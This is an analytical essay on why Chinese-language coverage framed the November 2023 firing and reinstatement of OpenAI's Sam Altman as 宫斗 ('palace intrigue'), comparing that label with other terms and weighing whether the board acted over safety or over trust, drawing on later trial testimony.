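# The Chinese "palace intrigue" (宫斗) framing of Sam Altman's firing and return at OpenAI

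## The five days at OpenAI and the meaning of 宫斗

OpenAI is the San Francisco company that released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022. It began as a nonprofit in 2015, and in 2023 the nonprofit's board still controlled the whole business. On 17 November 2023 the board dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive and a co-founder. Five days later Altman had the job back, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him had lost their seats.

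Many Chinese-language outlets called the affair a 宫斗 (gōngdòu), or "palace intrigue", the word for scheming among rivals at an imperial court. Many also explained it as a fight between a cautious scientific camp and an aggressive commercial one. These two claims need separate evidence, because colleagues can plot against each other without disagreeing about AI, and can settle deep disagreements about AI openly.

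### From Friday to Wednesday

All times below are in San Francisco time. Beijing is sixteen hours ahead, so when Altman was fired at about noon on Friday 17 November, it was about four on Saturday morning there. Chinese accounts can therefore date events a day later than American ones.

On Thursday, Altman appeared at a business summit in San Francisco as OpenAI's chief executive. That evening Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist and a board member, scheduled a call with him for the next day. Altman joined by video around noon on Friday and learned that he had been fired. Within half an hour, Sutskever told Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president and board chairman, about the firing on another video call. OpenAI announced it publicly soon after.

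In that announcement, OpenAI (2023) said the board had concluded, after a "deliberative review process", that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board". The directors said this had hindered them in carrying out their responsibilities and that they no longer had confidence in him, but they gave no example. They made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive with immediate effect and began searching for a permanent one. Brockman would step down as chair but keep his job, reporting to the new chief executive. An Associated Press report that Fortune (2023) carried the next day called Altman's exit "sudden and mostly unexplained".

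*The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*, an account by the AI-education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that the board briefed Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, shortly after Altman's call but did not notify the other investors. OpenAI's management team learned of the firing from the public announcement. Brockman resigned within hours. Three senior researchers, Jakub Pachocki, Aleksander Mądry and Szymon Sidor, also resigned.

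By Saturday 18 November the two sides were discussing Altman's return. According to press reports that weekend, the directors agreed in principle to resign and let him back, but then let a deadline pass. On Sunday Altman and Brockman came to OpenAI's headquarters to negotiate, with Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, as mediator. Murati, whom the board had made interim chief executive two days earlier, was trying to rehire Altman. The board instead replaced her that day with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming site Twitch. Two other technology executives had reportedly turned the job down.

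By Monday morning, 20 November, Nadella had announced that Altman, Brockman and the three researchers would join Microsoft, where Altman would run a new AI research group. The same day, OpenAI's staff published a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned and reinstated Altman. Eventually 745 of roughly 770 employees signed it, about 97 per cent, including Murati and Sutskever. Sutskever, who had told Brockman about the firing on Friday, now apologised publicly for his part in it.

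Shear held the job until Tuesday. He had threatened to resign unless the board produced evidence of wrongdoing by Altman, and he wrote that he was "deeply pleased by this result" when Altman returned. The agreement came late on Tuesday 21 November in California, when it was already Wednesday the 22nd in Beijing and on the American east coast, so sources differ by a day on when the affair ended. Altman and Brockman got their jobs back but not their board seats, and Altman accepted an internal investigation into his conduct. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, became chair of a new three-person board, whose other members were the economist Larry Summers and Adam D'Angelo, a director from the old board.

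### The six directors

The board had six members on the morning of 17 November. It published no vote count, but removing a director took a majority, or four votes. Altman was the target and Brockman heard about the decision only afterwards, so the other four must all have supported it.

| Director | Position in November 2023 | Part in the removal | After the settlement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman | Chief executive, co-founder | Lost his job and his seat | Chief executive again, without a seat until March 2024 |
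| Greg Brockman | President, co-founder, chairman of the board | Lost the chair and his seat; resigned the same day | Returned to the company, without a seat |
| Ilya Sutskever | Chief scientist, co-founder | Voted to remove Altman; signed the employees' letter three days later | Left the board |
| Adam D'Angelo | Chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora | Voted to remove Altman | Stayed on the board |
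| Tasha McCauley | Technology entrepreneur | Voted to remove Altman | Left the board |
| Helen Toner | Researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology | Voted to remove Altman | Left the board |

D'Angelo and Sutskever make it hard to describe the outcome as a clean victory of one side over another. D'Angelo voted to dismiss Altman, then sat on the board that oversaw him after his return. Sutskever helped to remove Altman and later asked for him back, but still lost his board seat.

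### The word and the television genre

Most people learned the word 宫斗 from television. Li (2018), in *Catch Phrase*, a language column for English-speaking readers in Shenzhen, explains the parts of 宫斗剧, the name of the genre. 宫 (gōng) is short for 皇宫, "imperial palace", 斗 (dòu) is a power struggle, and 剧 (jù) is a drama series. Without 剧, the term means the struggle itself. In the traditional script used in Hong Kong and Taiwan, it is written 宮鬥.

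The usual English translation, "palace intrigue", appears in *“Palace intrigue” drama 宮鬥劇*, an entry in a University of Hong Kong glossary for interpreters. It conveys the scheming, but an English reader is likely to think of ministers and courtiers, whereas the fighters in a 宫斗 series are typically the emperor's wives and concubines. For this reason, Xu (2026), in *Why do Chinese men delight in ancient women’s fights?*, calls the genre "harem drama" and defines it as a branch of historical drama about the concubines' love stories, political struggles and personal conflicts.

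Xu dates the genre from the 1990s, while Li names *War and Beauty*, made by the Hong Kong broadcaster TVB in 2004, as the first popular example. The genre's great success came in 2011 with *Empresses in the Palace* (甄嬛传), a 76-episode series about a fictional concubine, Zhen Huan, at the court of the eighteenth-century Yongzheng emperor. It drew more than 4.4 billion views on a single streaming site, according to ChinaFile's *China's Favorite Villainess*. In 2018 *Story of Yanxi Palace* (延禧攻略), about a maid named Wei Yingluo who becomes a high-ranking consort, passed 15 billion views in under three months, according to Sixth Tone's *Binge-watching, China Style* (2018). Viewers streamed it 700 million times on its best day, The Economist's *Stressed-out Chinese love melodrama about courtly life* (2018) reported. A Chinese journalist writing about OpenAI in 2023 could assume that readers knew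 how such a story goes.

Readers also knew that the genre was slightly disreputable. The *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper, published an essay by the cultural-studies professor Tao Dongfeng attacking *Empresses in the Palace* for its effect on public morals. In January 2019 state media listed five harms of palace-intrigue dramas, and authorities in Shandong province took *Yanxi Palace* off the air and replaced it with a drama about modern life. A viewer in Li's sample dialogue complains that these series have no respect for history. Calling a real event a 宫斗 draws on some of this reputation, both mocking the event and presenting it as entertainment.

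*The Impervious Zhen Huan* (Luo, 2014) examines why people took costume melodrama for a guide to real life. Some commentators read *Empresses in the Palace* as a picture of what happens behind the closed doors of Chinese politics, and viewers found lessons in it about office survival and power. Luo argues that people had stopped expecting a clear public account of anything important, from food safety to high-speed rail accidents, and that they could discuss a fictional palace freely but not real politics behind closed doors. Luo is critical of the habit, arguing that people who believe everything comes down to power and human nature stop inquiring into what actually happened, which allows the secrecy to continue.

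On the weekend of 18 November, the public had little more than the phrase "not consistently candid" to explain Altman's firing. Luo thinks audiences turn to palace intrigue to explain this kind of decision, one made in private with large consequences and almost no stated reasons. The label's popularity in those first days is therefore little evidence of its accuracy, because people would have used it either way.

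### From the harem to the office

Viewers connected palace dramas with office life. Zhou, in *The Story of Yanxi Palace*, describes urban women on Weibo, the Chinese microblogging site, who identified with Wei Yingluo's rise and saw something of their own competitive and insecure workplaces in the inner court. Sixth Tone noted a wave of online articles that promised to teach readers how to apply the show's lessons at work or in dating. An unsigned online dictionary entry, p8nda's *宫斗*, records that people sometimes mock office politics as 宫斗. The entry is weak evidence by itself, but it agrees with the critics' accounts of how viewers used the shows.

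Corporate power struggles had been described in terms of palace intrigue before OpenAI's. TechNode (2020) grouped together struggles at the online retailer Dangdang, the bitcoin-mining machine maker Bitmain, and the Chinese branch of the chip designer Arm. In each, executives who had lost their posts were trying to regain power, whether by grabbing the company seals, seeking the authorities' backing to recover a key position, or ignoring the board. In China a company seal serves the function of a chief executive's signature, and whoever holds the seals controls the company's legal affairs. Li Guoqing and Yu Yu founded Dangdang as a couple. After their marriage broke down, Li allegedly took the seals by force, which The China Project's *Dangdang’s divorce saga continues as co-founder Li Guoqing steals company seals* described as an attempt "to regain the throne". Forkast's *Bitmain drama escalates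 with new threats and use of force* describes an exiled founder storming the "corporate castle".

These accounts are in English, and none of them uses the word 宫斗. They show that writers on Chinese business were describing company fights in the language of courts and thrones three years before Altman's firing, but not how often Chinese reporters had already used the word itself for such fights. The fights do resemble the one at OpenAI, where a founder also lost his post and fought to get it back.

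### The parts of the plot

A palace-intrigue story centres on a ruler whose favour decides everything. Sixth Tone describes the emperor of *Yanxi Palace* as able to "make or break anyone at any time". The women of the palace can share his power only by winning his affection, usually by pushing a rival aside. Nobody in the story considers replacing him or doing without an emperor, so the favourites fight each other. Because an open attack would offend the ruler, they rely on secret alliances, planted evidence and friends who change sides.

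Then a character falls, quickly and often on a false charge. Zhen Huan brings down the empress by framing her for causing a miscarriage, and takes her place. A character who falls can also return. Zhen Huan leaves the palace for a Buddhist temple halfway through the series and comes back at a higher rank. The return lets the story continue because the character now knows who her enemies are, and a purge follows. *War and Beauty* is an extreme case, in which the concubines keep scheming as rebels storm the walls, until every one of them is dead or driven out.

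Luo compares Zhen Huan with another concubine, An Lingrong, who behaves in nearly the same way. Both set traps, deceive and betray, but audiences think Zhen Huan's enemies forced her to do these things, while they see An Lingrong's tricks as proof of a bad character. So anyone telling a palace-intrigue story has to choose a protagonist. From Altman's point of view, the five days at OpenAI are a story of betrayal and return, but from Toner's or McCauley's, they are about directors who tried to discipline a powerful man and lost their seats for it.

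The rivals' motives matter even more for judging the label. Rivals in a 宫斗 want rank, safety or revenge. They do not disagree about how to govern the empire, and each would be content with the present arrangement if she were at the top of it.

### Coup, forced abdication and dispute over the line

Chinese writers had other labels available, and each implies a different story.

政变 (zhèngbiàn), literally a change in government, means a coup, or sudden seizure of power. A coup requires plotters and a target, but not favourites, a long rivalry or a restoration. The term fits Friday 17 November better than the whole week. The comparison isn't specifically Chinese. DeepLearning.AI, citing the startup author Eric Ries, remarked that boardroom coups are sometimes part of startup life, and Sutskever had to deny at a staff meeting that the firing was a hostile takeover.

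逼宫 (bīgōng), "forcing the palace", means pressing a ruler to give up power. At OpenAI, it could describe the board's firing of Altman on the Friday, if Altman was the ruler, or the staff's demand on the Monday that the directors resign, if the ruler was the board, which had the power to dismiss him. The second reading fits the word better because the employees could not remove anyone themselves, and a 逼宫 works by pressuring someone who must agree to go.

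路线之争 (lùxiàn zhī zhēng) means "a dispute over the line". 路线 is a route or line, and also the Chinese Communist Party's term for a general political course, so the phrase suggests a serious quarrel about direction rather than a squabble over who holds which post. A writer who uses it for OpenAI is claiming that the people involved wanted to take the organisation in different directions, which is close to the two-camp explanation.

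"Coup" and "forcing the palace" describe how people fought, and "dispute over the line" describes what they fought about. 宫斗 describes a method, secret scheming, and hints at a motive, personal advantage. Secret scheming is compatible with a dispute over the line, and many political movements have had both, but the motive of personal advantage is harder to reconcile with such a dispute. Using 宫斗 in its full sense for November 2023 therefore requires evidence that people manoeuvred in secret and that they did so for position. The secrecy is much easier to establish than the motive.

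## How Chinese coverage told the story as palace intrigue

世昕 (2023) wrote the most complete palace-intrigue version of the affair for Ciweigongshe (刺猬公社), an outlet that covers China's media and internet industries. The article came out before the outcome was known. Its account ends in the early hours of 21 November, Beijing time, when Altman was due to join Microsoft and 650 of OpenAI's 770 employees had signed the letter against the board. The text used here is a repost on Coinlive, a cryptocurrency news site, and may differ slightly from the original.

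### "OpenAI's 72 hours of palace intrigue"

The story opens on the Thursday evening in an Oakland warehouse, where Altman is talking to artists about AI when Sutskever messages him about a video meeting the next day. 世昕 writes that behind the message the 刀斧手 were ready. In Chinese historical fiction, these men with swords and axes hide near a banquet until the host signals them to kill a guest. A chronology follows under the heading OpenAI"宫斗"72小时 ("OpenAI's 72 hours of palace intrigue"). Its five episodes are titled beginning, reversal, negotiation, choice and departure, with times for both California and Beijing.

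In 世昕's account, Altman falls at a "trial" before four directors, who also remove Brockman without his knowledge. 世昕 gives the vote as 4:2, but an unsigned Chinese account from the first weekend, also on Coinlive, notes that Altman and Brockman had no chance to vote. 世昕 probably got the two opposing votes by subtracting the four directors who agreed from the board's six seats, and the figure makes a private agreement look like a contested vote.

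Sutskever changes sides when he signs the employees' letter. 世昕 calls this black humour and says Sutskever had "betrayed" the other directors. Chinese internet users also read Altman's hearts on X as signs of a ruler's favour. Altman was reposting his employees' messages with one heart each, but gave Sutskever's apology three. The users took one heart to mean "you can come with me to Microsoft" and three to mean "you can't".

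世昕 drew on a second genre for the return, 爽文 (shuǎngwén), web fiction that gratifies readers by letting a wronged hero triumph. When Altman walked into OpenAI's office on Sunday with a visitor's badge, the story seemed to have become one, in which a heartlessly fired chief executive would regain his "throne" with everyone's support and punish the directors. Then the talks failed and the board hired Shear. Altman did get the job back a day or so after 世昕's account stops, but the 爽文 comparison was hardly a prediction, since the press had been reporting negotiations over his return since Saturday.

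世昕's article asks whether the firing was really a spur-of-the-moment 宫斗 and answers that it was "at root" a 路线之争, a dispute over the line to follow. 宫斗 still describes how the directors acted, but 路线之争 explains their motive. The article traces the dispute to OpenAI's developer conference on 6 November, where Altman presented a new model, GPT-4 Turbo, and a store for customised chatbots. Sutskever and other scientists had come to think that the company was straying from its intended course, and two outside directors with academic backgrounds, "conservatives" like him, gave him the votes to fire Altman.

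世昕 had little evidence for why the board fired Altman, and the article hedges its explanation with "perhaps". An OpenAI memo that became public on 18 November attributed the firing to a breakdown in communication with the board and ruled out malfeasance. 世昕 infers from this that the real disagreement was probably about the company's direction, but a board can stop trusting an executive for many other reasons. Sutskever's statement to staff that the board was doing its duty to the nonprofit's mission is better evidence for the inference. 世昕 attributes a motive of personal gain only to Altman's supporters, remarking that the employees' loyalty also had to do with the "huge wealth" his commercial push was bringing them.

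### A conflict of ideas beneath the plot

By the following Monday Altman was back, and the *International Finance News*, a Chinese financial newspaper, gave the affair most of a page. *OpenAI动荡背后的理想与现实* ("Ideals and reality behind the turmoil at OpenAI"; 蔡, 马 and 秦, 2023) called it a 宫斗 (palace intrigue), a 政变 (coup), a 逼宫 (forcing the palace) and a "Game of Thrones", a series whose Chinese title literally means "game of power". The article said employees "picked sides", called Sutskever the "defector", and cited rumours that D'Angelo and Toner were secretly behind the plot. It described Microsoft, the presumed winner, as having carried out a 阳谋, a scheme pursued in full view, as opposed to a 阴谋 (conspiracy).

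The reporters also kept some distance from these words. They wrote of "so-called" plots that outsiders enjoyed watching, and said that a deeper conflict of ideas about AI had surfaced, between "commercial radicalism" and "scientific conservatism". Altman gave speeches, met politicians and pushed ChatGPT's commercial growth, while Sutskever lived simply, worried about risk and jointly led a team working to keep future, far more capable AI in line with human values. OpenAI had promised that team 20 per cent of its computing power.

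All of this came from the public record of the two men's work and character, not from the board's discussions. About two weeks before the firing, Sutskever had told *MIT Technology Review* that people would one day choose to merge with machines, which fits badly with the description of him as a conservative.

*The Story of Sam Altman and OpenAI*, which Bojie Li posted on 19 November on Zhihu, China's best-known question-and-answer site, describes a different division. Its English version has a "business faction" under Altman and a "research faction" under Sutskever competing for GPUs, the scarce chips on which AI models run. The business faction wanted the chips to serve ChatGPT's users and the new store. The research faction wanted them for safety research, but also for AI agents and GPT-5, the next and more powerful model, so in Li's account the researchers were not trying to slow AI down.

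Li also gives Microsoft a role, writing that it wanted OpenAI to supply technology for Microsoft to package and sell, whereas OpenAI's store would reach customers directly.

Much of the essay relies on unsourced claims introduced with "it is said". Its most concrete evidence is that Sutskever had not reposted any of OpenAI's messages since early October. The essay also refers to "investor representatives" on the board, although there were none. 蔡 and colleagues noted that the independent directors held no shares in the company.

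The two-camp explanation replaced an earlier guess that investors had thrown out a founder. In *OpenAI* (2023), a post also dated 19 November, a Chinese blogger described making this switch within 24 hours. The blogger had first blamed "the power of capital" and now blamed an "anti-capital force" made up of Sutskever and Murati, who the blogger thought were acting against the chatbot store. Murati was in fact trying to rehire Altman that weekend. The blogger admitted to perhaps preferring the first version for its tragic undertones. 世昕 corrected the same guess, telling readers that Altman was more like capital's spokesman than its victim.

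### Doubts within the coverage

Global Times' *Chinese netizens let their imaginations run wild as Sam Altman returns* (2023), published in English by a Beijing state newspaper, describes Altman as the fundraiser and Sutskever as the worried engineer. But it also quotes Li Zonghui, who studies AI law at the Nanjing University of Aeronautics and Astronautics and thought the differences were "not that significant". He argued that research needs a great deal of money even if a company puts safety and ethics first. This is a reasonable point about OpenAI, where Sutskever's work depended on computing power that Altman's deals paid for. The two could still have quarrelled over priorities, because people who agree that they need money can disagree about what to do to get it.

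In the same article, Zhu Rongsheng of Tsinghua University said that no such controversy over risk and speed had broken out in China because the government had regulated AI early, while companies were busy exploring what the technology could do.

Some coverage sympathized with the directors, though this was rarer than doubt about the camps. Coinlive's unsigned account reports Silicon Valley's complaints that the board lacked experience, and describes Altman and Brockman as victims of a governance structure they had designed themselves. But it ends with the hope that this structure will last and that OpenAI will become something other than another technology giant, which suggests that the writer saw more than a struggle for position.

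### How the story reached Chinese readers

The first reports came from American sites. *突发!Sam Altman被赶下OpenAI CEO 宝座* (2023), dated 18 November, retells a report from the technology site TechCrunch and translates OpenAI's announcement. The headline means "Breaking: Sam Altman driven from OpenAI's CEO throne", but the article is sober. 宝座 (throne) is a common metaphor for any top position, so the headline is weak evidence that its writer had a palace drama in mind.

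Chinese writers relied heavily on an account of the firing that Brockman published on X on Friday night. *OpenAI’s ex-chairman accuses board of going rogue in firing Altman* (O'Brien, 2023) reported it the next day. Coinlive follows Brockman's post almost minute by minute, from Sutskever's text message at 12:19 to the video link four minutes later. Bojie Li cites "Greg's revelations", 世昕 retells the post, and 蔡 and colleagues use it to identify Sutskever as the man in charge. The directors published no comparable account that weekend. The central scene in all four versions, in which four people ambush two others on separate calls, therefore came from one of the two people ambushed. This helps to explain why Altman so easily became the protagonist.

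The coverage garbled some details. Coinlive's account seems to place Brockman on the call where Altman was fired, but a few lines later it says he learned of the firing on another call.

Direct translation was slower and kept closer to the original tone. Fortune's Chinese site published Confino (2023) as *CEO被罢免,员工暴动,微软介入,OpenAI到底发生了什么?*, with the English text underneath. The translator rendered "corporate machinations" as 公司内部的阴谋 ("plots inside the company") and turned "mutinous" employees into a 暴动 ("riot"), but did not use 宫斗. The translation also kept the article's uncertainty, saying that even technology insiders did not know what the board and Altman had disagreed about and suggesting Altman's outside ventures or a clash of philosophies as possibilities. It appeared on 22 November, the day Altman got his old job back, but covered events only up to the 20th and still said he was joining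 Microsoft.

The translated articles thus provided the plots and camps, and Chinese writers added the word 宫斗 when they retold the story for their own readers. This order is likely but not certain, because there are so few texts to compare.

### Altman as Ultraman

The articles also differed in how they wrote Altman's name in Chinese. Confino's translator used 奥尔特曼 (Ào'ěrtèmàn), which closely follows the English pronunciation. 世昕 and Coinlive used the shorter 奥特曼 (Àotèmàn), which is also the Chinese name of Ultraman, a giant superhero who protects the Earth from monsters in a long-running Japanese television series.

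Anyone who grew up with the Ultraman series would notice that Altman shares the hero's Chinese name, 奥特曼. 世昕 writes that the eagerly awaited 奥特曼归位, "Altman's return to his place", failed to happen on Sunday night, and the phrase could be an episode title. But 奥特曼 is a natural way to write the surname, and these writers used it in plain reporting without joking about the coincidence, so the name doesn't prove that a writer took Altman's side.

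### The same story in English

English-language writers were dramatising the affair at the same time. On 18 November Fortune's *Here are the latest twists in the OpenAI shakeup* (2023) was already calling it a "boardroom coup". VentureBeat also used the label, in an article that likened the weekend to a Shakespearean tragedy. Kantrowitz, in *Sam Altman Returns To OpenAI*, called the return a "counter-coup". The opening of a column carried by OODA Loop described what amounted to a palace plot, though it didn't use the term. It compared the events with *Succession*, the American television series about a family fighting over a media company, and described a star chief executive "betrayed by his chief scientist". CJR's *What the chaos at OpenAI says about the future of the industry* (2023) compared them with the satirical comedy *Silicon Valley* instead.

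The comparison with Steve Jobs, whom Apple pushed out in 1985 and later took back, also spread to Chinese coverage. Lichtenberg and Ivanova (2023) reported it on 18 November in *Silicon Valley leaders are calling Sam Altman's firing the biggest tech scandal*. Coinlive's account repeated it that weekend, adding Twitter co-founder Jack Dorsey to the comparison and using the phrase 王者归来 ("the king returns"). 蔡 and colleagues later wrote that outsiders had thought Altman was following Jobs's "script".

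English-language writers also explained the firing as a conflict between two camps. Karen Hao and Charlie Warzel of *The Atlantic* called it "the culmination of a power struggle between the company's two ideological extremes", one eager for rapid commercialisation and the other afraid that AI could threaten humanity. *A tale of two camps* (Goudarzi, 2023), in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, quoted them. The software developer Willison (2023) thought their reporting strongly supported the view that the firing came from disagreement over commercial speed and safety research. *OpenAI and the Events that Caused the Crazy Four Days* (Solis) identified the "two factions" as Sutskever and Toner against Altman and Brockman. Coinlive's account divides the four people in the same way.

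Chinese writers did not invent the two camps. Coinlive attributes parts of its story to unnamed reports and insiders, and Global Times attributes Sutskever's leading role to "media reports." *The Atlantic*'s sentence also combines a power struggle with a disagreement about ideas, as 世昕 did with 宫斗 and 路线之争. Chinese writers added the word 宫斗, which linked the story to the palace intrigue genre.

### How common was the word?

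Global Times wrote that the "internal power fight" at OpenAI had "swept across Chinese social media", but it gave no number of posts or views. No published count shows how often Weibo users called the affair a 宫斗.

None of the Weibo jokes that the newspaper collected is about palaces either. "Even Netflix couldn't write this," some users wrote. Others suggested that David Fincher, who directed *The Social Network*, about the founding of Facebook, was making another film with its star, Jesse Eisenberg. One user imagined that a time traveller had arranged Altman's dismissal to delay a dangerous version of ChatGPT and give humanity more time. Global Times published in English, so its phrase "power struggle" may translate 宫斗 or a more neutral term such as 内斗 ("infighting").

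The terms in Chinese accounts varied a good deal:

| Date | Account | Words for the affair | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18–19 November 2023 | Coinlive | 政变 (coup) | "Profit" and "non-profit" factions |
| 19 November 2023 | *The Story of Sam Altman and OpenAI* | "Coup" in the English version | Business and research factions, with Microsoft as a third party |
| About 21 November 2023 | 世昕 | 宫斗, 内斗 (infighting), 路线之争 (dispute over the line) | Scientists against rapid commercialisation |
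| 22 November 2023 | Confino, in translation | 阴谋 (plots) | Unknown, with several possibilities |
| 22 November 2023 | Global Times, in English | "Internal power struggle" | Two camps, with one expert doubtful |
| 27 November 2023 | 蔡 and colleagues | 宫斗, 政变, 逼宫 (forcing the palace), 路线之争 | A conflict of ideas beneath the plots |

Only two of these accounts certainly used 宫斗, and both came from mainland outlets. Six accounts are too few to represent the Chinese press, and whether newspapers in Taiwan, Hong Kong or Singapore wrote 宮鬥 about OpenAI is unknown. The evidence that the word was familiar is stronger, since 世昕 put it in a heading without explaining it, and 蔡 and colleagues treated it as one of the plots the public was already enjoying. It is safe to say that 宫斗 was a recognised label for the affair within days, but nobody has shown that it was the usual one, and the case for 政变 is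 at least as strong.

Later Chinese coverage used more neutral terms. *萨姆·奥尔特曼证实重回OpenAI董事会* (Gerut, 2024), published on Fortune's Chinese site in March, reported that a law firm's review had attributed the firing to a "loss of trust", not to worries about product safety or the pace of development. *OpenAI前CTO回忆奥特曼被罢免* (凤凰网科技, 2026), a June report based on a Bloomberg story, called the affair a 董事会权力斗争 ("boardroom power struggle").

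That November, the Chinese business magazine 中国企业家杂志 retold the OpenAI story for managers under the headline *因“缺乏信任”被罢免的CEO，如何重返董事会？* (2026), or "How did a CEO dismissed for 'lack of trust' return to the board?" The magazine took its account from the Chinese edition of a book by Karen Hao, the co-author of *The Atlantic*'s 2023 report, who drew on more than 300 interviews. That edition's subtitle refers to OpenAI's "power conflict" and the future of humanity. These articles show Chinese writers describing the same struggle without the term 宫斗, though they are too few to show that it had fallen out of use by 2026.

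## Was it a fight between safety and speed?

Evidence supports the two-camp explanation, in which cautious directors fired a chief executive who was hurrying to sell AI. As early as 2019, Altman wrote to staff about the "tribes" inside OpenAI. According to Murati's notes from 2022, people at OpenAI cited $100 million in revenue more than any other goal, GeekWire reports from its review of more than 200 documents in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. Altman had told employees that Microsoft's leaders wanted OpenAI to reach that figure before investing as much as $10 billion more. In November 2022, OpenAI released ChatGPT without telling its board.

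Later events also fit this reading. Sutskever left in May 2024, and OpenAI soon disbanded the safety team he had co-led, Piedmont Exedra (2026) reported from the trial of Musk's suit. Rosie Campbell, a former safety employee, told the jury that the company had turned from research towards commercial products. She also worried that the directors who joined after Altman's return lacked "the same kind of safety experience" as their predecessors (Piedmont Exedra, 2026).

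Perhaps the best evidence is a remark by Toner that Sutskever recalled in a sworn deposition in October 2025. After the firing, executives warned the directors that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and that this would be inconsistent with its mission. Toner answered that the company's destruction would be consistent with the mission, which a director of an ordinary company would be unlikely to say.

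### Products, speed and doctrine

The two-camp explanation conflates selling products, moving fast, and believing on principle that AI should advance as fast as possible. Altman certainly sold products, and his urgency in the following exchange was ordinary commercial urgency. When Nadella asked him in January 2023 when OpenAI would start charging for ChatGPT, Altman wrote that he hoped to be ready by the end of the month, and that the only real reason for rushing was that the company had run out of capacity. By then it had turned away 50 million people.

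Sutskever did not oppose money or scale. He testified that after an OpenAI system beat an elite video-game player in 2017, the founders realised they would "need a big computer" and discussed for-profit structures to pay for it. He took part in those discussions. Campbell told the jury that huge amounts of computing power were needed for commercial products but "not necessarily needed to achieve the mission". People at OpenAI did disagree about this, but Sutskever and Altman had once agreed.

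There is little sign that Altman was an accelerationist. In February 2023 Musk texted him that "the fate of civilization is at stake", and Altman replied "i agree with that". Internal Tech Emails' *The fate of civilization is at stake* (2026) reproduces the exchange from the court record. In May Altman and Sutskever both signed a public statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Altman also attended the British government's AI Safety Summit two weeks before he was fired. An accelerationist would have said something else, although Altman had reasons to say such things whether or not he meant them, particularly to Musk, whom he was asking to stop his public attacks.

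The supposed safety camp was also less united than it looked. In *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, Sutskever says that in 2023, before the discussions about Altman, he dealt with Toner "not too frequently" and with McCauley not often either. In October 2023 Toner published an article that criticised OpenAI and praised Anthropic, a rival founded by former OpenAI employees. Sutskever thought this "not far from obviously inappropriate" for a director. He discussed with Altman whether Toner should leave the board and at least at one point supported her leaving, but within weeks he voted with her to remove Altman.

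Sutskever testified that the directors also disagreed about a proposal for Anthropic to merge with OpenAI and take over its leadership, which they discussed briefly on the weekend after the firing. He said he was "very unhappy about it", while the others were "a lot more supportive", Toner most of all. Toner has disputed his account. In either account, Sutskever, whom Chinese and American writers cast as the leader of the cautious side, didn't want to hand OpenAI to its more safety-minded rival.

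### What the witnesses gave as the reason

Musk co-founded OpenAI, left its board in 2018 and sued in 2024, accusing Altman, Brockman and the company of abandoning the nonprofit's mission in order to enrich insiders. The case reached a jury in Oakland in the spring of 2026. Musk's lawyers wanted to show that Altman was dishonest and that OpenAI had neglected its mission, so they had a strong reason to bring up any safety dispute behind the firing, but the witnesses talked mostly about honesty.

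Toner said in video testimony, "A phrase we used was 'a pattern of behavior,' so no one single cause" (Associated Press, in Newsday, 2026). The pattern concerned Altman's honesty and candour and his resistance to the board's oversight. Slashdot's *Sam Altman's Management Style Comes Under the Microscope At OpenAI Trial* has a longer extract, which adds his "manipulation of board processes" and concerns that two of his senior managers had raised with the directors. McCauley said, "We had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us." She spoke of "buckets of concerns" and "repeated crisis events", and said that others at the company had begun to copy Altman's dishonesty.

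The two managers were evidently Sutskever and Murati. Toner traced the decision to Sutskever confiding in her. After Sutskever talked with the three independent directors, one or all of them, most likely D'Angelo, asked him for screenshots, and he put together a 52-page document. On its first page he accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying", undermining his executives and setting them against each other. He thought firing Altman was the right response. He sent the document as a disappearing email because he feared a leak, and kept it from Altman because he believed that if Altman knew of the discussions, he "would just find a way to make them disappear". He wrote a separate memo criticising Brockman.

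Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026) reported that Sutskever had spent about a year collecting this evidence. His deposition gives a slightly different account, in which he had been considering Altman's removal for "at least a year". He said that "planning" was the wrong word, because it was not feasible until several directors had left and the majority was no longer "obviously friendly with Sam". Waiting for the board to change looks a good deal like palace intrigue, whatever his motive was.

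In the document, Sutskever also accused Altman of creating "an environment not conducive to the development of safe artificial general intelligence", meaning AI that matches people in every area. On the stand, he said more broadly that Altman's conduct was "not conducive to any grand goal", including safe AI. So he thought that a company whose executives could not trust each other would fail at anything difficult, which is a weaker claim than saying Altman was reckless about AI.

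Murati said more bluntly that her issue with Altman was not about safety but about "Sam creating chaos", in recorded testimony quoted in Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026). She complained that he would tell one person one thing and someone else "completely the opposite". Her account matters because most or all of the screenshots in Sutskever's document came from her.

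The board's first choice of successor, Murati, also suggests that its main aim was not to stop OpenAI selling its products. In 2022 she had been the company's vice president of applied AI and partnerships, a role closer to the products than to safety research. Shear, who had called for slower AI development before the board hired him, wrote on 20 November 2023 that the board had not removed Altman over any specific disagreement about safety. He also wrote that he would not have taken the job without the board's support for commercialising the models. He was new and still asking the directors for their evidence, so he was reporting what they had told him.

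*The New Yorker*'s April 2026 investigation, by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, described memos by Sutskever, Dario Amodei and others as "an accumulation of alleged deceptions and manipulations", according to Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman's trustworthiness* (2026). Some directors took the documents as proof that Altman, whose job "entrusted him with the future of humanity", could not be trusted. The complaint is still about trust, but it would have mattered much less to them at a company with less at stake.

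Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *OpenAI: The Battle of the Board: Ilya's Testimony* goes furthest in rejecting the two camps. He argues that the attempt to fire Altman was "mostly not a fight over AI safety" and concerned "ordinary business issues". He thinks Altman's side then drew attention away from Altman's conduct by blaming the AI safety movement and effective altruism, a philanthropic movement with many members who worry about AI. The testimony supports his claim about the reasons for the firing better than his claim about the blame. Calling the issues "ordinary" also goes too far, given what some of the alleged lies were about.

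### Where safety comes in

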